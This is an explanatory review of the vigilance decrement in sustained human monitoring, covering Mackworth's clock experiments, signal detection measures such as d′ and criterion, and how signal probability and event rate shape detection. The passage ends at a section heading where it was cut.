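# Vigilance decrement and the limits of sustained human monitoring

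## What a long watch is and how the decline was found

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, that occurs when people watch for rare events without a break. It affects people who are awake, trained and trying, even on tasks that look easy. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1940s. Their findings matter for work that requires this kind of watching, such as air traffic control, nuclear power station monitoring, factory inspection, airport security and the monitoring of hospital patients.

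The research began during the Second World War, when British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and radar observers on board watched their scopes for the "blips" that indicated German submarines. The observers were well trained and highly motivated, but they missed more blips as a patrol wore on, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and the submarines went on to attack Allied shipping. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to explain the decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates this request to 1943. The RAF also needed to schedule its observers, and *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the aim of the research as finding the best shift length for airborne radar operators.

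### The clock test

Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then built a laboratory task with the same features: a monotonous setting, a display that swept round like a radar beam, and a signal that seldom came. A 6-inch pointer, like a clock hand, moved in a circle over a plain white surface. It moved one equal step every second but occasionally jumped two steps at once. The observer had to report each double jump, and did so by pressing a Morse key, according to Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*, the page for a modern computer version. The main form of the test lasted two hours.

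Accounts differ on how often the double jumps came. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. PsyToolkit, a software package for psychology experiments, gives each step a chance of just over half a percent of being a double jump. These two figures agree, since a half-hour has 1,800 one-second steps and 12 is 0.67 percent of them. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, which would be 1 percent. All three can be right if the 12 double jumps in each half-hour fell within 20 minutes. Some accounts give 12 every 30 seconds, which must be a mistake, because two in every five steps would then be double jumps. At 12 per half-hour, a two-hour watch had 48 double jumps in roughly 7,200 steps.

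Observers caught roughly 85 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly 75 percent in the second. They lost only a few more points over the third and fourth. Shalev calls the fall drastic, which is fair given how surprising it was scientifically, but it came to about one extra miss per half-hour. Mackworth also ran one-hour watches, and pairs of half-hour watches with a half-hour's rest between them. Detection recovered after the rest.

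The results soon became relevant beyond radar. Mackworth worked at the applied psychology unit that Britain's Medical Research Council set up in 1944. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit* records that Kenneth Craik, the applied psychology unit's first director, already connected the watch-keeping studies with the length of work periods in industry. By the 1950s the unit had recognized that workers were becoming monitors of complex equipment.

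### Terms and a running example

The running example is a watcher who sees 600 events an hour, of which 6 are signals. The events might be parcels on a belt, readings on a screen or entries in a log.

A vigil, or watch, is an unbroken period of watching for rare signals, and the watcher is the person whose job is to detect them. An event is anything that comes up for inspection, and a signal is an event that the watcher must report. The event rate counts signals and non-signals together, so here it is 10 per minute. Signal probability is the share of events that are signals, here 1 percent.

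Signal probability and the time between signals are different measures, though they are easy to confuse. Mackworth's observers saw 60 events a minute and had a signal every two and a half minutes on average. The watcher in the example waits ten minutes on average for a signal. Yet each event is more likely to be a signal in the example (1 percent) than on the clock (0.67 percent), because the clock produced more non-signal events between signals.

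A hit is a report of a real signal, and a false alarm is a report when there was none. In each hour, the watcher has 6 chances of a hit and 594 chances of a false alarm. Both usually become less frequent as a watch goes on. This could mean that the watcher has become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity), or only more reluctant to report them (a higher criterion).

### How vigilance differs from alertness, busy attention and search

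Researchers use "vigilance" loosely, which can matter in practice because a remedy for sleepiness may do little for wandering attention. Hemmerich and colleagues sort the neighboring ideas by two properties. One is direction, meaning whether attention points at something in particular. Alertness is a general readiness to respond and has no direction. It drifts slowly with the time of day and jumps briefly after a warning or a sudden noise. Vigilance has a direction, because the watcher is attending to one display for one kind of signal. A person can therefore be wide awake and still be a poor watcher if their attention has moved elsewhere.

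The other property is intensity, meaning how much processing the task demands from moment to moment. Hemmerich and colleagues use it to separate vigilance from sustained attention. In their example, driving on a long, straight, empty highway takes vigilance because the driver seldom has to respond to anything, while driving in rush-hour city traffic takes sustained attention because the driver must continuously track lights, pedestrians and other cars. Many other researchers treat the two terms as synonyms. The difference is also a matter of degree. A watch with 600 events an hour is more like highway driving, but one with 6,000 might not be.

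*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, rejects the complaint that the term "vigilance" is ambiguous and uses the dictionary definition, "alertly watchful". On that view, the open question is how changes in that state affect detection. For someone running a watch, the dispute matters mainly when choosing a test, because tests with "vigilance" in their names measure quite different things.

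In a vigilance task the watcher knows where to look but not when the signal will come, whereas in visual search the watcher doesn't know where the target is, or whether there is one. Teichner (1972) made this distinction in *Predicting Human Performance III*, which pooled the early experiments and left out studies in which people searched freely across a scene. Real jobs often combine the two. An airport screener searches each bag for a weapon, and the shift as a whole is a vigil in which each bag is an event. Mackworth called the clock test "prolonged visual search" in the title of his 1948 paper, though it involved very little searching because the watcher looked only at a pointer on a bare dial.

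### The tasks that came after the clock

Four later tasks turn up again and again in the research.

In the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), a stimulus appears at random intervals and the person responds as fast as possible. Every stimulus is a signal, so the person doesn't have to distinguish signals from other stimuli. Researchers measure the speed and variability of responses and count lapses, which on this task are responses that take 500 milliseconds or longer.

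The sustained attention to response task (SART) reverses the usual arrangement. The person presses a key for each frequent event, typically a digit, and must hold back when a rare target appears. The error of interest is pressing at the target, which can result from responding too quickly as well as from inattention.

The continuous performance task, which Millisecond dates to work by Rosvold in 1956, is closer to the clock test. Letters or pictures appear one after another and the person responds only to a rare target. In a common variant, the target is an X that comes right after an A, so the person must also remember the previous letter.

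Fernando Luna and Juan Lupiáñez, who co-wrote Hemmerich and colleagues' review, helped to develop the ANTI-Vea, a newer, composite task. On most trials the person reports which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows beside it. On some trials the central arrow is noticeably out of line, and the person must press a different key. On others a running counter appears, and the person must stop it as quickly as possible.

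The last two kinds of trial measure two abilities separately. Executive vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals and giving the unusual response they require. When it declines, hits fall. Arousal vigilance is the ability to keep reacting quickly to something that requires no choice of response. When it declines, reactions become slower and more erratic. Under this division, the clock test mainly measures executive vigilance and the PVT mainly measures arousal vigilance. The watcher in the running example needs both, but the job is to pick 6 events out of 600, and a good PVT score is weak evidence that a person can do that.

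### The shape of the decline

Experiments after Mackworth's mostly found the same curve, with a steep early fall and then a flatter stretch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, drawing on a later review by Teichner, reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. Under very demanding conditions, the fall can begin within the first few minutes. Responses also slow down. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, McCormack found that detection times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

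Teichner's 1972 analysis is the most useful check on this picture, partly because he was so critical of the evidence. He plotted together the results of 37 studies published between 1950 and 1971, all using one kind of simple visual signal in a more or less known place. None of the studies was really acceptable by his own standards, and he had to relax those standards to have any data at all. Few studies had measured how well people could detect the signal before the vigil began, so there was often no firm baseline for measuring a decline.

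Teichner found that for stationary signals, such as a change in the brightness of a light, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses. He assumed the difference came from tired eyes, a separate process from any failure of attention. If he was right, some of the decline Mackworth measured in the founding experiment may have been eye fatigue, because a jumping clock hand is a moving signal.

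Teichner also objected that many experimenters reported one percentage for each 10, 20 or 30 minutes, because blocks that long average away the steepest part of the curve. If detection was already falling during Mackworth's first half-hour, for example, his observers must have started above the 85 percent they averaged in that block. Experimenters often had little choice, since with rare signals it takes a long time to collect enough of them to compute a percentage. The problem is worse in the running example. Half or more of the decline is likely to happen in the first 15 minutes, but only one or two signals arrive in that time.

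The level of performance is how well a watcher does overall, and the slope is how fast performance falls during the vigil. One can vary without the other. The Dalhousie review reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour and watchers who knew where the signals would appear. The first curve falls from near 85 percent to about 75. The second falls from about 67 percent to slightly above 50 after two hours. The third falls from about 72 percent to about the same level in 80 minutes. All three show a decrement, but an employer would care at least as much that the first group began so far ahead of the others.

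Suppose the watcher in the running example did as well as Mackworth's observers. A two-hour watch has 12 signals. The watcher would miss just under two of them at a steady detection rate of 85 percent, and just under three with the decline. The decline adds about one miss, so most of the misses would have happened without it.

All of these curves are group averages, and they often fit individuals badly. If ten watchers each drop abruptly at different moments, their average will be a smooth slope that none of them followed. Individual scores also vary by chance. With 12 signals in a half-hour, one more miss lowers a person's score by eight points. If that person's true rate is 85 percent, luck will typically shift the score by about ten points, which is as large as the fall Mackworth found between the first half-hour and the second. In the running example, an average half-hour has only three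 signals, so the watcher can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent in it.

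## Measuring how well a person is watching

A watcher who reported a signal at every event would have a hit rate of 100 percent without distinguishing signals from other events. Hit rates alone therefore can't show whether a watcher has become less sensitive or only more cautious. Many studies still rely on them, which Hemmerich and colleagues count among the field's weaknesses.

Researchers in the 1950s who recorded false alarms usually treated them as guesses, and lowered the hit rate slightly to allow for lucky guesses. *The vigilance decrement* describes how the British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued against this practice at a symposium in 1961. He and Margaret Gregory had asked watchers how sure they were of each judgment. The answers fitted signal detection theory, which psychologists had begun to apply to perception a few years earlier, but did not fit a mixture of real detections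 and blind guesses.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies because events differ and because eyes and brains are noisy. On a graph, the evidence from non-signals forms a bell curve, and the evidence from signals forms another farther to the right. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The watcher reports any event whose evidence exceeds a cutoff. The criterion, c, is the position of that cutoff measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so a positive value means the watcher is cautious about reporting signals.

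Both come from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of non-signals that the watcher reports.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. In most spreadsheets the function is NORM.S.INV.

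Suppose the watcher in the running example starts with a hit rate of 77 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. The z values are about 0.75 and −1.75, so d′ is 2.5 and c is 0.5. The table shows what happens if the watcher then becomes either more cautious or less sensitive.

| | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits per hour (of 6) | False alarms per hour (of 594) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
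| Start of the watch | 2.5 | 0.5 | 77% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 24 |
| More cautious | 2.5 | 0.9 | 64% | 1.6% | 3.8 | 9 |
| Less sensitive | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 4.1 | 40 |

The watcher loses less than one hit an hour in either case, so a supervisor who saw only the hits could not tell the two cases apart. False alarms fall from 24 an hour to 9 in one case and rise to 40 in the other. Nearly all the information about what has gone wrong is therefore in the false alarms, which most supervisors would regard as a nuisance.

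The first experimenters to use these measures disagreed. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that time on watch makes people more cautious. That same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor used a clock hand that occasionally paused and found that d′ itself declined. John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed the field in 1977 and found that growing caution was the consistent result and that significant losses of d′, when they occurred, were around 20 percent. In 1995, by contrast, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the large majority, though some kinds of task produced much larger losses than others. The average loss was a substantial 0.73 on a standardized scale.

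### When there are no false alarms

See's result depends on measuring d′, which is difficult in many vigils because watchers make almost no false alarms. If F is zero, z(F) is minus infinity and the formulas have no finite value. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of events before dividing. With no false alarms in 300 non-signals, F becomes 0.5/301, or 0.17 percent.

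This correction can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a watcher's true d′ stays at 4.0 while c rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Hits fall from 84 to 69 percent, and the true false-alarm rate falls from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 4,300. With only 300 non-signals in each period, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times, and the correction replaces both zeros with the same rate, 0.17 percent. The calculated d′ then drops from about 3.9 to 3.4, and the calculated c rises by only 0.25, half of the real change. A half-hour in the running example has 297 non-signals, so a careful watcher could easily produce these numbers.

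Published results can be ambiguous in the same way. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that average d′ was 3.88, 3.50, 3.13 and 3.22 in four successive ten-minute blocks, while the criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Calculated from the formulas, the hit rate of a person with these average values would have fallen from about 96 percent in the first block to 86 percent in the third, while the false-alarm rate would have hardly changed, going from roughly 1.5 to 2 percent. A real loss of sensitivity combined with more caution would produce this pattern, but more caution alone might too, if corrections for zero false-alarm counts kept the calculated rate from falling.

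Some researchers instead use A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination and can be calculated even when there are no false alarms. A worse problem with A′ is that it falls when only the criterion changes. In the table's first case, A′ is 0.93. It drops to 0.90 when the watcher becomes more cautious and to 0.89 when the watcher becomes less sensitive, so it barely distinguishes the two changes. *The vigilance decrement* cites two experiments with the ANTI-Vea, the composite arrow task, in which A′ fell by about 0.02 over the session. Caution alone could explain that fall. In a later and larger ANTI-Vea study, the loss appeared only in people whose false-alarm rate was already close to zero.

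In simulations described in the same review, McCarley and colleagues confirmed the fault in A′ and found that measures using the log-linear correction performed much better. The 300-event example is more extreme than most, because the watcher would average less than one false alarm in either period. No correction can recover the difference between false-alarm rates of 1 in 740 and 1 in 4,300 from 300 events. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, add that the number of trials and the difficulty of the task can also distort d′.

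### The dispute over lures

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) challenged half a century of findings by arguing that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that false alarms begin near zero and cannot fall further. When observers become more cautious, the only visible change is that they miss more signals, which is mistaken for a loss of sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues tested this with a task in which false alarms were common enough to decline. People watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, while for the other group some were lures, such as "canary" and "lobster", which name animals without four legs. Lures appeared as often as four-legged animals. When the researchers scored all the responses together, the results showed both groups becoming more cautious and apparently losing sensitivity.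 When they compared hits with false alarms to lures alone, the increase in caution remained but the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues objected to both the scoring and the task in their 2017 reply, *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Lures add a third bell curve between those for ordinary words and signals. This creates three sensitivities to measure (signal against lure, lure against ordinary word, signal against ordinary word) and two possible cutoffs, but the lure-only score captures just one part of this. People did the 12-minute task online, wherever they liked. It also required them to judge meanings, whereas most of the evidence for sensitivity losses comes from tasks in which people judge physical features such as brightness.

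Fraulini and colleagues accepted that very low false-alarm rates bias d′, but pointed out that they also distort measures of caution. The 300-event example supports this, since the measured shift in criterion was only half the real shift. A floor on false alarms therefore leaves the cause of a decline undetermined and does not show that sensitivity was stable.

The same five researchers, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, then ran the word task in a laboratory with 130 students, 63 of them with lures (*Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, 2018). Each student saw five blocks of 100 words, at 1.3 seconds a word, with 10 signals in each block. Hits and false alarms both fell over time and responses slowed, although hits in the lure group partly recovered toward the end. The students became more cautious, and their sensitivity rose whether measured by d′, A′ or the lure-only score. This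 was stronger evidence against sensitivity loss than Thomson's own result, and his critics obtained it under controlled conditions.

This evidence still comes from one brief task with words. The lures also lowered the hit rate, so they did more than provide opportunities for false alarms. The arithmetic behind the floor effect is sound, and because of it See's 1995 analysis probably overestimates the average loss of sensitivity, but nobody has shown by how much. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that rejecting sensitivity loss entirely is unwarranted and recommends repeating the analysis with measures that avoid the floor effect.

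### Separating lapses with psychometric curves

The formulas for d′ and c also assume that the watcher takes in every event. Suppose the watcher in the first row of the table keeps the same sensitivity and criterion but fails to take in 10 percent of events, perhaps by looking away or daydreaming. Hits fall from 77 to 70 percent and false alarms from 4.0 to 3.6 percent. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.3 and a c of 0.64, which wrongly suggests that the watcher has become less sensitive and more cautious.

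Two rates cannot settle three or four unknowns. A psychometric curve supplies more information by using events of many strengths. If the task is to report pairs of dots that are too far apart, for example, the experimenter varies the spacing and plots how often people report a signal at each distance. The result is usually an S-shaped curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain how to read it:

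- The curve's left-to-right position shows the criterion. A more cautious watcher needs a wider gap before reporting, so the whole curve moves right.
- Its steepness shows sensitivity. A less sensitive watcher confuses a wider range of gaps, and the curve becomes flatter.
- Its upper limit shows lapses. An attentive watcher reports nearly all of the widest gaps, so a curve that levels off at 90 percent suggests that the watcher isn't processing some events at all.
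- Its lower limit shows guesses, meaning reports of a signal when the gap was plainly too small.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) introduced this method to vigilance research in an experiment with 99 young adults. They found all three suspected changes between the early and late parts of the watch: more caution, less sensitivity and more lapses. For a time this was the best evidence that sensitivity losses are real, because the method avoids the floor problem.

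Later studies have mostly failed to find the sensitivity loss. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted psychometric curves to existing ANTI-Vea data from 553 people and found clear changes in the criterion and the lapse rate but not in sensitivity. They suggested that memory explains the difference from McCarley and Yamani's results, because people in that task had to remember how wide a gap counted as a signal. If that memory became less precise during the watch, their judgments would become less accurate even though they could see as well as before.

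An online replication with 129 people also found little sign of a loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021) compared the first and last four minutes of the watch. It found "decisive" evidence for more lapses, "strong" evidence for more caution and only "anecdotal" evidence for lower sensitivity. These are standard labels for strength of evidence, and "anecdotal" evidence should change a reader's mind very little. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported much the same result from a preregistered replication.

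*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a study of 356 people, provides the strongest evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The task was again to judge the gap between two marks, this time through flickering visual noise and at 40 events a minute, conditions chosen to encourage such a loss. The study found decisive evidence that none occurred. It also reanalyzed an earlier study and traced the apparent loss there to a misspecified model. If the model used to fit a psychometric curve omits something that affects responses, such as guessing, the omission will distort another estimate.

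Gyles and colleagues' number-monitoring task shows that a steady hit rate can hide changes. Participants played a cybersecurity officer. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit readings and had to judge whether they came from normal traffic, which averaged 490, or malicious traffic, which averaged 510. Among the 180 people analyzed, neither hits nor false alarms clearly changed over 12 minutes. But the model estimated that lapses rose from 5 to 7 percent of events while people became better at averaging the numbers, and the two effects partly canceled out. During supposed lapses in the first block, people pressed the key 70 percent of the time, which is more than expected if they weren't paying attention. The lapse estimate therefore probably includes slips and hasty presses as well as mind wandering.

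Another way to separate lapses from caution is to require an answer to every event. In most vigils, a person who doesn't respond may have decided the event wasn't a signal or may not have been looking. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) proposed building on a task in which pictures follow one another at a fixed pace and people report the few that stay on screen slightly longer. Performance falls within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decline several times in one session and collect more data. False alarms are normally rare in this task too, so Skinner and Giesbrecht suggested increasing them by changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of signals.

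In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) then tested a version in which people had to answer "short" or "long" for every picture. Hits and false alarms both declined across blocks of about five minutes. The criterion rose, and d′ did not measurably change. People also left more pictures unanswered over time, but these omissions did not explain the rise in the criterion.

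Across these studies, growing caution is the best-supported cause of falling hit rates, followed by lapses. A real loss of sensitivity seems possible when the watcher has to remember what a signal looks like. However, signals were much more common in these studies than in most real watches. They made up 10 percent of events in Skinner and colleagues' task, 20 percent in the number task and about 25 percent in the ANTI-Vea, compared with 1 percent in the running example. Several of the studies also share authors and a method.

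### Scoring a watch

Scoring starts with a record of when each event appeared, whether it was a signal, what the watcher answered and how long the answer took. From this a supervisor can count hits, misses, false alarms and correctly passed non-signals, as well as unanswered events if the watcher must answer every time. The supervisor should decide beforehand how late an answer can come and still count. Gyles and colleagues, for example, credited a key press to an event until the next one replaced it on screen.

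Measuring performance also requires knowing which events were signals, either by inspecting the events again later or by planting known signals. Planted signals should be few, because they raise the signal probability and may change how the watcher behaves. Practice sessions should also contain few signals. If half the practice events are signals, the watcher will start the task expecting too many, and some of the later fall in reports will only be an adjustment to the real rate.

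Ten-minute blocks are a reasonable compromise for the running example. Gyles and colleagues used four-minute blocks because performance can start to fall within five minutes, but at 10 events a minute a four-minute block would usually contain no signals, and even a ten-minute block has only one on average. Pooling the same ten minutes from many watches, such as minutes 0 to 10 of every shift, solves this. After 200 watches, each block would have about 200 signals, and the chance error in the difference between two blocks would be about four percentage points. That is enough data to detect a fall from 85 to 75 percent, but far too little to prove that a watcher almost never misses a very rare failure.

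False alarms give an earlier warning. If the watcher's criterion rises from 0.5 to 0.9 between the first half-hour and the second, four one-hour watches will yield about 48 false alarms in the first halves and 19 in the second. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance. A supervisor who sees false alarms drop like this should check the hits before concluding that the watcher has improved.

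Next, the supervisor adds up the counts in each block, applies the log-linear correction to hits and false alarms, and calculates d′ and c. The correction should be applied to every block, even those without zeros, so that all blocks are treated the same. Swets and Kristofferson advised in 1970 that false-alarm rates should exceed 2 percent and that d′ should lie between 1 and 2. Below that false-alarm rate, a fall in d′ is weak evidence for any conclusion, and reporting the raw hits and false alarms is safer.

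An experimenter can meet those targets by making signals fainter, but someone running a real watch usually can't. Harry Jerison, an early vigilance researcher, objected to the practice even in the laboratory, arguing that inducing false alarms might remove the features that make a task a vigil. Confidence ratings are a less intrusive option. If the watcher marks each event as "surely a signal", "probably", "probably not" or "surely not", each boundary between ratings acts as a separate cutoff. The supervisor then has three pairs of hit and false-alarm rates instead of one, and can estimate d′ from all of them. But the watcher must respond to every event, which changes the job.

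A few unmistakable planted signals can roughly measure lapses, by the same logic as the upper limit of a psychometric curve. If a watcher misses 5 of 100 signals that anyone paying attention would report, the lapse rate is around 5 percent. With so few signals, the true rate could easily be 2 or 11 percent.

The last step is to separate a person's level, the average across the first and last blocks, from their slope, the difference between those blocks. Gyles and colleagues' model gives both for each person, and an analyst can also calculate them by hand for d′ and c. A watcher whose d′ stays at 2.5 while c goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has a d′ level of 2.5 with a slope of zero, and a c level of 0.7 with a slope of +0.4. Comparing slopes in z units is better than comparing them in percentage points, because a drop in hits from 95 to 85 percent is more than twice as large in z units as a drop from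 65 to 55 percent, though both are ten points.

Slopes are also much harder to measure than levels. When two blocks are equally noisy, the difference between them has twice the chance error of their average, so it takes four times as many watches to estimate a person's slope as precisely as their level. A supervisor with a month of records may be able to tell who watches well, but will often have too little data to tell whose performance is declining fastest.

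## Judging how hard a watch is from its signals and events

Scoring a watch can take months of records, but a designer can roughly forecast its difficulty from how rare the signals are, how fast events arrive, whether the watcher has to remember what a signal looks like, and how much a signal stands out. Rare signals mainly make people less willing to report them. Fast events and reliance on memory may make people worse at telling signals from non-signals, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looked in the 1990s.

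### Signal probability

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, had five groups of people watch a display for 40 minutes. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the signal was a row with one slightly larger disk. Signals made up 2, 6, 18, 24 or 36 percent of events, depending on the group, so the number per session ranged from about 24 to about 430. Groups with more signals detected a larger share of them and also made more false alarms, and signal probability affected the criterion but not d′.

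People therefore become more cautious as signals become rarer. *The vigilance decrement* describes a shift "from liberal to conservative" as signals became more common, but this must be a slip. Hits and false alarms both rose, which means people were reporting signals more readily, and the review's own graph shows the criterion falling. The graph also shows the criterion rising during the session, especially in the groups with few signals.

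### The best criterion for rare signals

Caution about rare signals is often sensible. Before the watcher in the running example looks at an event, the odds are 99 to 1 against its being a signal. Evidence that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two bell curves multiplies the odds of a signal by e^(d′x). If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the watcher should report only when the evidence multiplies the odds by more than 99. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, weaker evidence is enough. For a signal probability p, the best criterion is

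c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k] / d′

When 1 percent of events are signals, d′ is 2.5, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the best criterion is ln(99)/2.5, or 1.84. The table shows how the best criterion changes as misses become more harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | Hits per hour (of 6) | False alarms per hour (of 594) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 28% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
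| 10 | 0.92 | 63% | 3.8 | 9 |
| 28 | 0.50 | 77% | 4.6 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 89% | 5.4 | 63 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best possible watcher misses about 72 percent of the signals and makes about five mistakes an hour, nearly all of them misses. Someone who reported nothing would make six. A watcher with a criterion of 0.5 makes about 25 mistakes an hour, and that criterion is the better choice only if a miss is about 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

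An employer who complains about misses should therefore work out this ratio and tell it to the watcher. A watcher whose criterion rises from 0.5 to 0.9 is behaving as if a miss were as bad as about 10 false alarms instead of 28. That could be a failure of attention or a reasonable guess about what the employer wants after a morning of false alarms.

### Expectancy and probability matching

The formula gives the best criterion but doesn't explain why people's criteria rise during a watch. One explanation is that people start with the wrong expectations. Deese suggested in 1955 that a watcher keeps a kind of running average of past signals and uses it to predict future ones. In the 1970s Craig developed this into an account based on probability matching, the tendency of trained and informed observers to make about as many reports as there are signals. *The vigilance decrement* describes his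 analysis of 30 published studies, in which people typically began by reporting more often than signals occurred, and the ratio of reports to signals then fell toward one.

The watcher in the example starts by making about 28 reports an hour, counting hits and false alarms, for 6 signals. To match the number of reports to the number of signals, the watcher must raise the criterion from 0.5 to about 1.3. About three of the six reports each hour would then be hits and three would be false alarms, so the watcher would miss half the signals with no loss of sensitivity. By the formula, matching is the best policy only if a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm.

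Craig's account fits the common finding that hits and false alarms fall together. It explains the decrement less well in experienced watchers, such as the wartime radar observers, who should know the signal rate before a watch starts.

The account also implies that the decline should shrink when signals are more common, because there is less to adjust to. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, asked 56 people to spot longer-lasting pictures, with signal probabilities of 10, 15 and 20 percent. Detection fell over time, and these modest changes in probability did not remove the decline. That range is too narrow to rule out matching, since all three rates are far above those of most real watches. Unlike Baddeley and Colquhoun, the researchers found that d′ was higher when signals were more common and that it fell over time.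 But people responded only to signals, so lapses may account for part of that fall.

### Rare targets in visual search

Vision researchers call signal probability "prevalence" and have studied it mostly in search tasks such as finding a weapon in a bag. When Wolfe and colleagues lowered target prevalence from 50 percent to 1 percent, misses rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards.

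Wolfe's searchers may still have been more willing to report a target than was optimal if misses and false alarms were equally bad. If they were unbiased when targets appeared in 50 percent of searches, their 7 percent miss rate implies a d′ of about 3. With that d′, the best criterion at 1 percent prevalence would have made them miss about half the targets, but they missed only 30 percent.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on. People searching an image therefore also have to decide when to stop looking, and they stop sooner when targets are rare. Targets are extremely rare in mammography, with three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, well below the 1 percent in the running example.

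*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40 to 60 percent and one of 30 percent or less. Low prevalence raised the criterion by 1.8 on a standardized scale, a very large effect, and did not reliably change sensitivity. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but 1.8 may be too high, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

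The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that nothing was there, so they come to expect nothing. Few real watches provide such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that do may exaggerate the problem. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the opposite way and begin to count more borderline cases as members of the rare category. A watcher with a vague standard and no feedback might therefore produce more false alarms as signals become rarer.

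A recent experiment suggests that people also miss rare targets because they get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the displays, people were asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence often added little to their predictions. The margins between the competing statistical models were usually small, and the researchers concluded that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well.

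The low-prevalence group reported clearly more mind-wandering only after displays with a T, which makes the mind-wandering explanation less convincing. People could not know in advance whether a display contained a T, so if rare targets made their minds wander, this should have shown up in displays with and without one. Finding the T may have made people more likely to say that they had been concentrating, in which case part of the link between mind-wandering and misses exists because whether people found the T affected what they reported.

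### Event rate

A faster stream of events makes a watch harder. Watchers detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their performance usually falls more steeply during the vigil. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that some researchers consider event rate the most powerful feature, partly because it changes the effects of others, such as signal strength and the regularity of signal timing.

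The effect of event rate is easy to confuse with the effect of signal probability. If the watcher in the example still had 6 signals an hour but saw 30 events a minute instead of 10, signal probability would fall from 1 percent to 0.33 percent, and that alone should make the watcher more cautious about reporting a signal. When experimenters added signals to keep the probability the same, performance was still worse at the faster rate.

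Irregular timing also makes a watch harder. When events come at fixed intervals, such as every six seconds, a watcher can rest between them without missing anything. When Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, people had to watch continuously and performed worse. Evenly spaced parcels on a belt are therefore easier to watch than the same number of log entries arriving in bursts.

### Comparing with memory or with what is on display

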